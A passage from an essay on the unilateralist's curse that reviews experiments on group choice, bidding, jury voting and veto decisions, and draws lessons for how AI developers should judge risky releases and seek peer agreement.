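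Baldava's simulation in *Unilateralist*, based on one of these games, illustrates the mistake. A group has to pick the box that contains a prize. It opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member gets a private clue of known reliability. In a group of three, members should insist on B when they are about 75% sure, and people do so at about 76%. In a group of forty, they should wait until they are about 96% sure, but people still insist at about 77%. If all forty used the 77% threshold, they would wrongly open B about 89% of the time when the prize was in A, compared with about 6% at the 96% threshold. Baldava wrote the simulation for a course and approximated the experimental data, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

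Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced excessive action when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of companies deciding on a dangerous release may be in this position, so the experiments don't prove that such companies will act too often. But *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* reports that people become less confident when they decide for others, regardless of how well they perform, so they will hesitate over good steps as well as bad ones.

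In bidding experiments, people have bid both too much and too little. In 1994 Charles Holt and Roger Sherman had volunteers bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares their average bids with fully rational bids in three versions of the experiment. In the first, where ignoring the seller's knowledge would lead people to bid too much, the volunteers offered 3.78 instead of about 3. In the second, where it would lead people to bid too little, they offered 0.74 instead of about 1. In the third, where it made no difference, they offered 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2. A general rule to be more cautious would have improved the bids in the first version and made them worse in the second.

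Experienced firms may do better. In a 2003 study of federal auctions in the United States, Hendricks and co-authors found that companies bid rationally. But companies that bid repeatedly find out what they bought and can adjust their next bid. An AI developer gets much less practice with irreversible releases, and it may never learn what harm a release did.

Experiments on juries are more encouraging. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, finds that jurors who need a unanimous verdict sometimes vote to convict against their own impression, though generally less than the theory predicts. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) finds similar behavior among jurors who were not told how reliable their information was. Those jurors were closer to a developer's position, since a developer doesn't know exactly how often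 its analysis is right.

People find it especially hard to trust good news from others. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) paired each participant with a partner who knew whether a gamble would pay. The gamble went ahead only if both voted for it. When the two would win or lose together, the participant should have voted for the gamble, because the partner would block any losing one. When one could win only if the other lost, the participant should have voted against it. Even when the partner was a computer whose rule they knew, only 43% of participants always voted correctly when interests were shared, compared with 74% when interests were opposed. A reviewer with a veto is in much the same position as a participant with shared interests. If reviewers give too little weight to their colleagues' approval, they will block too many good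 steps.

Understanding the reasoning wasn't enough to prevent these mistakes. Almost 90% of participants correctly answered every question about what their partner's vote implied, but so had more than three quarters of those who still chose wrongly when they played again. A developer whose staff have read about the curse may likewise fail to apply the reasoning when a release is due. It should therefore write down how many peers it will ask, and how much agreement it needs, before it knows their answers.

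Ali and colleagues trace part of the problem to missing feedback. People see the loss when they wrongly take a gamble, but they never see what they missed when they wrongly decline one. When interests were shared, 63% of participants always accepted the gamble after several rounds of seeing only the results of their own choices, compared with 76% when they could also see what would have happened if they had accepted. A developer can get some of this feedback by recording the steps it decides against, with its reasons and predictions, and checking what happens when someone else takes one.
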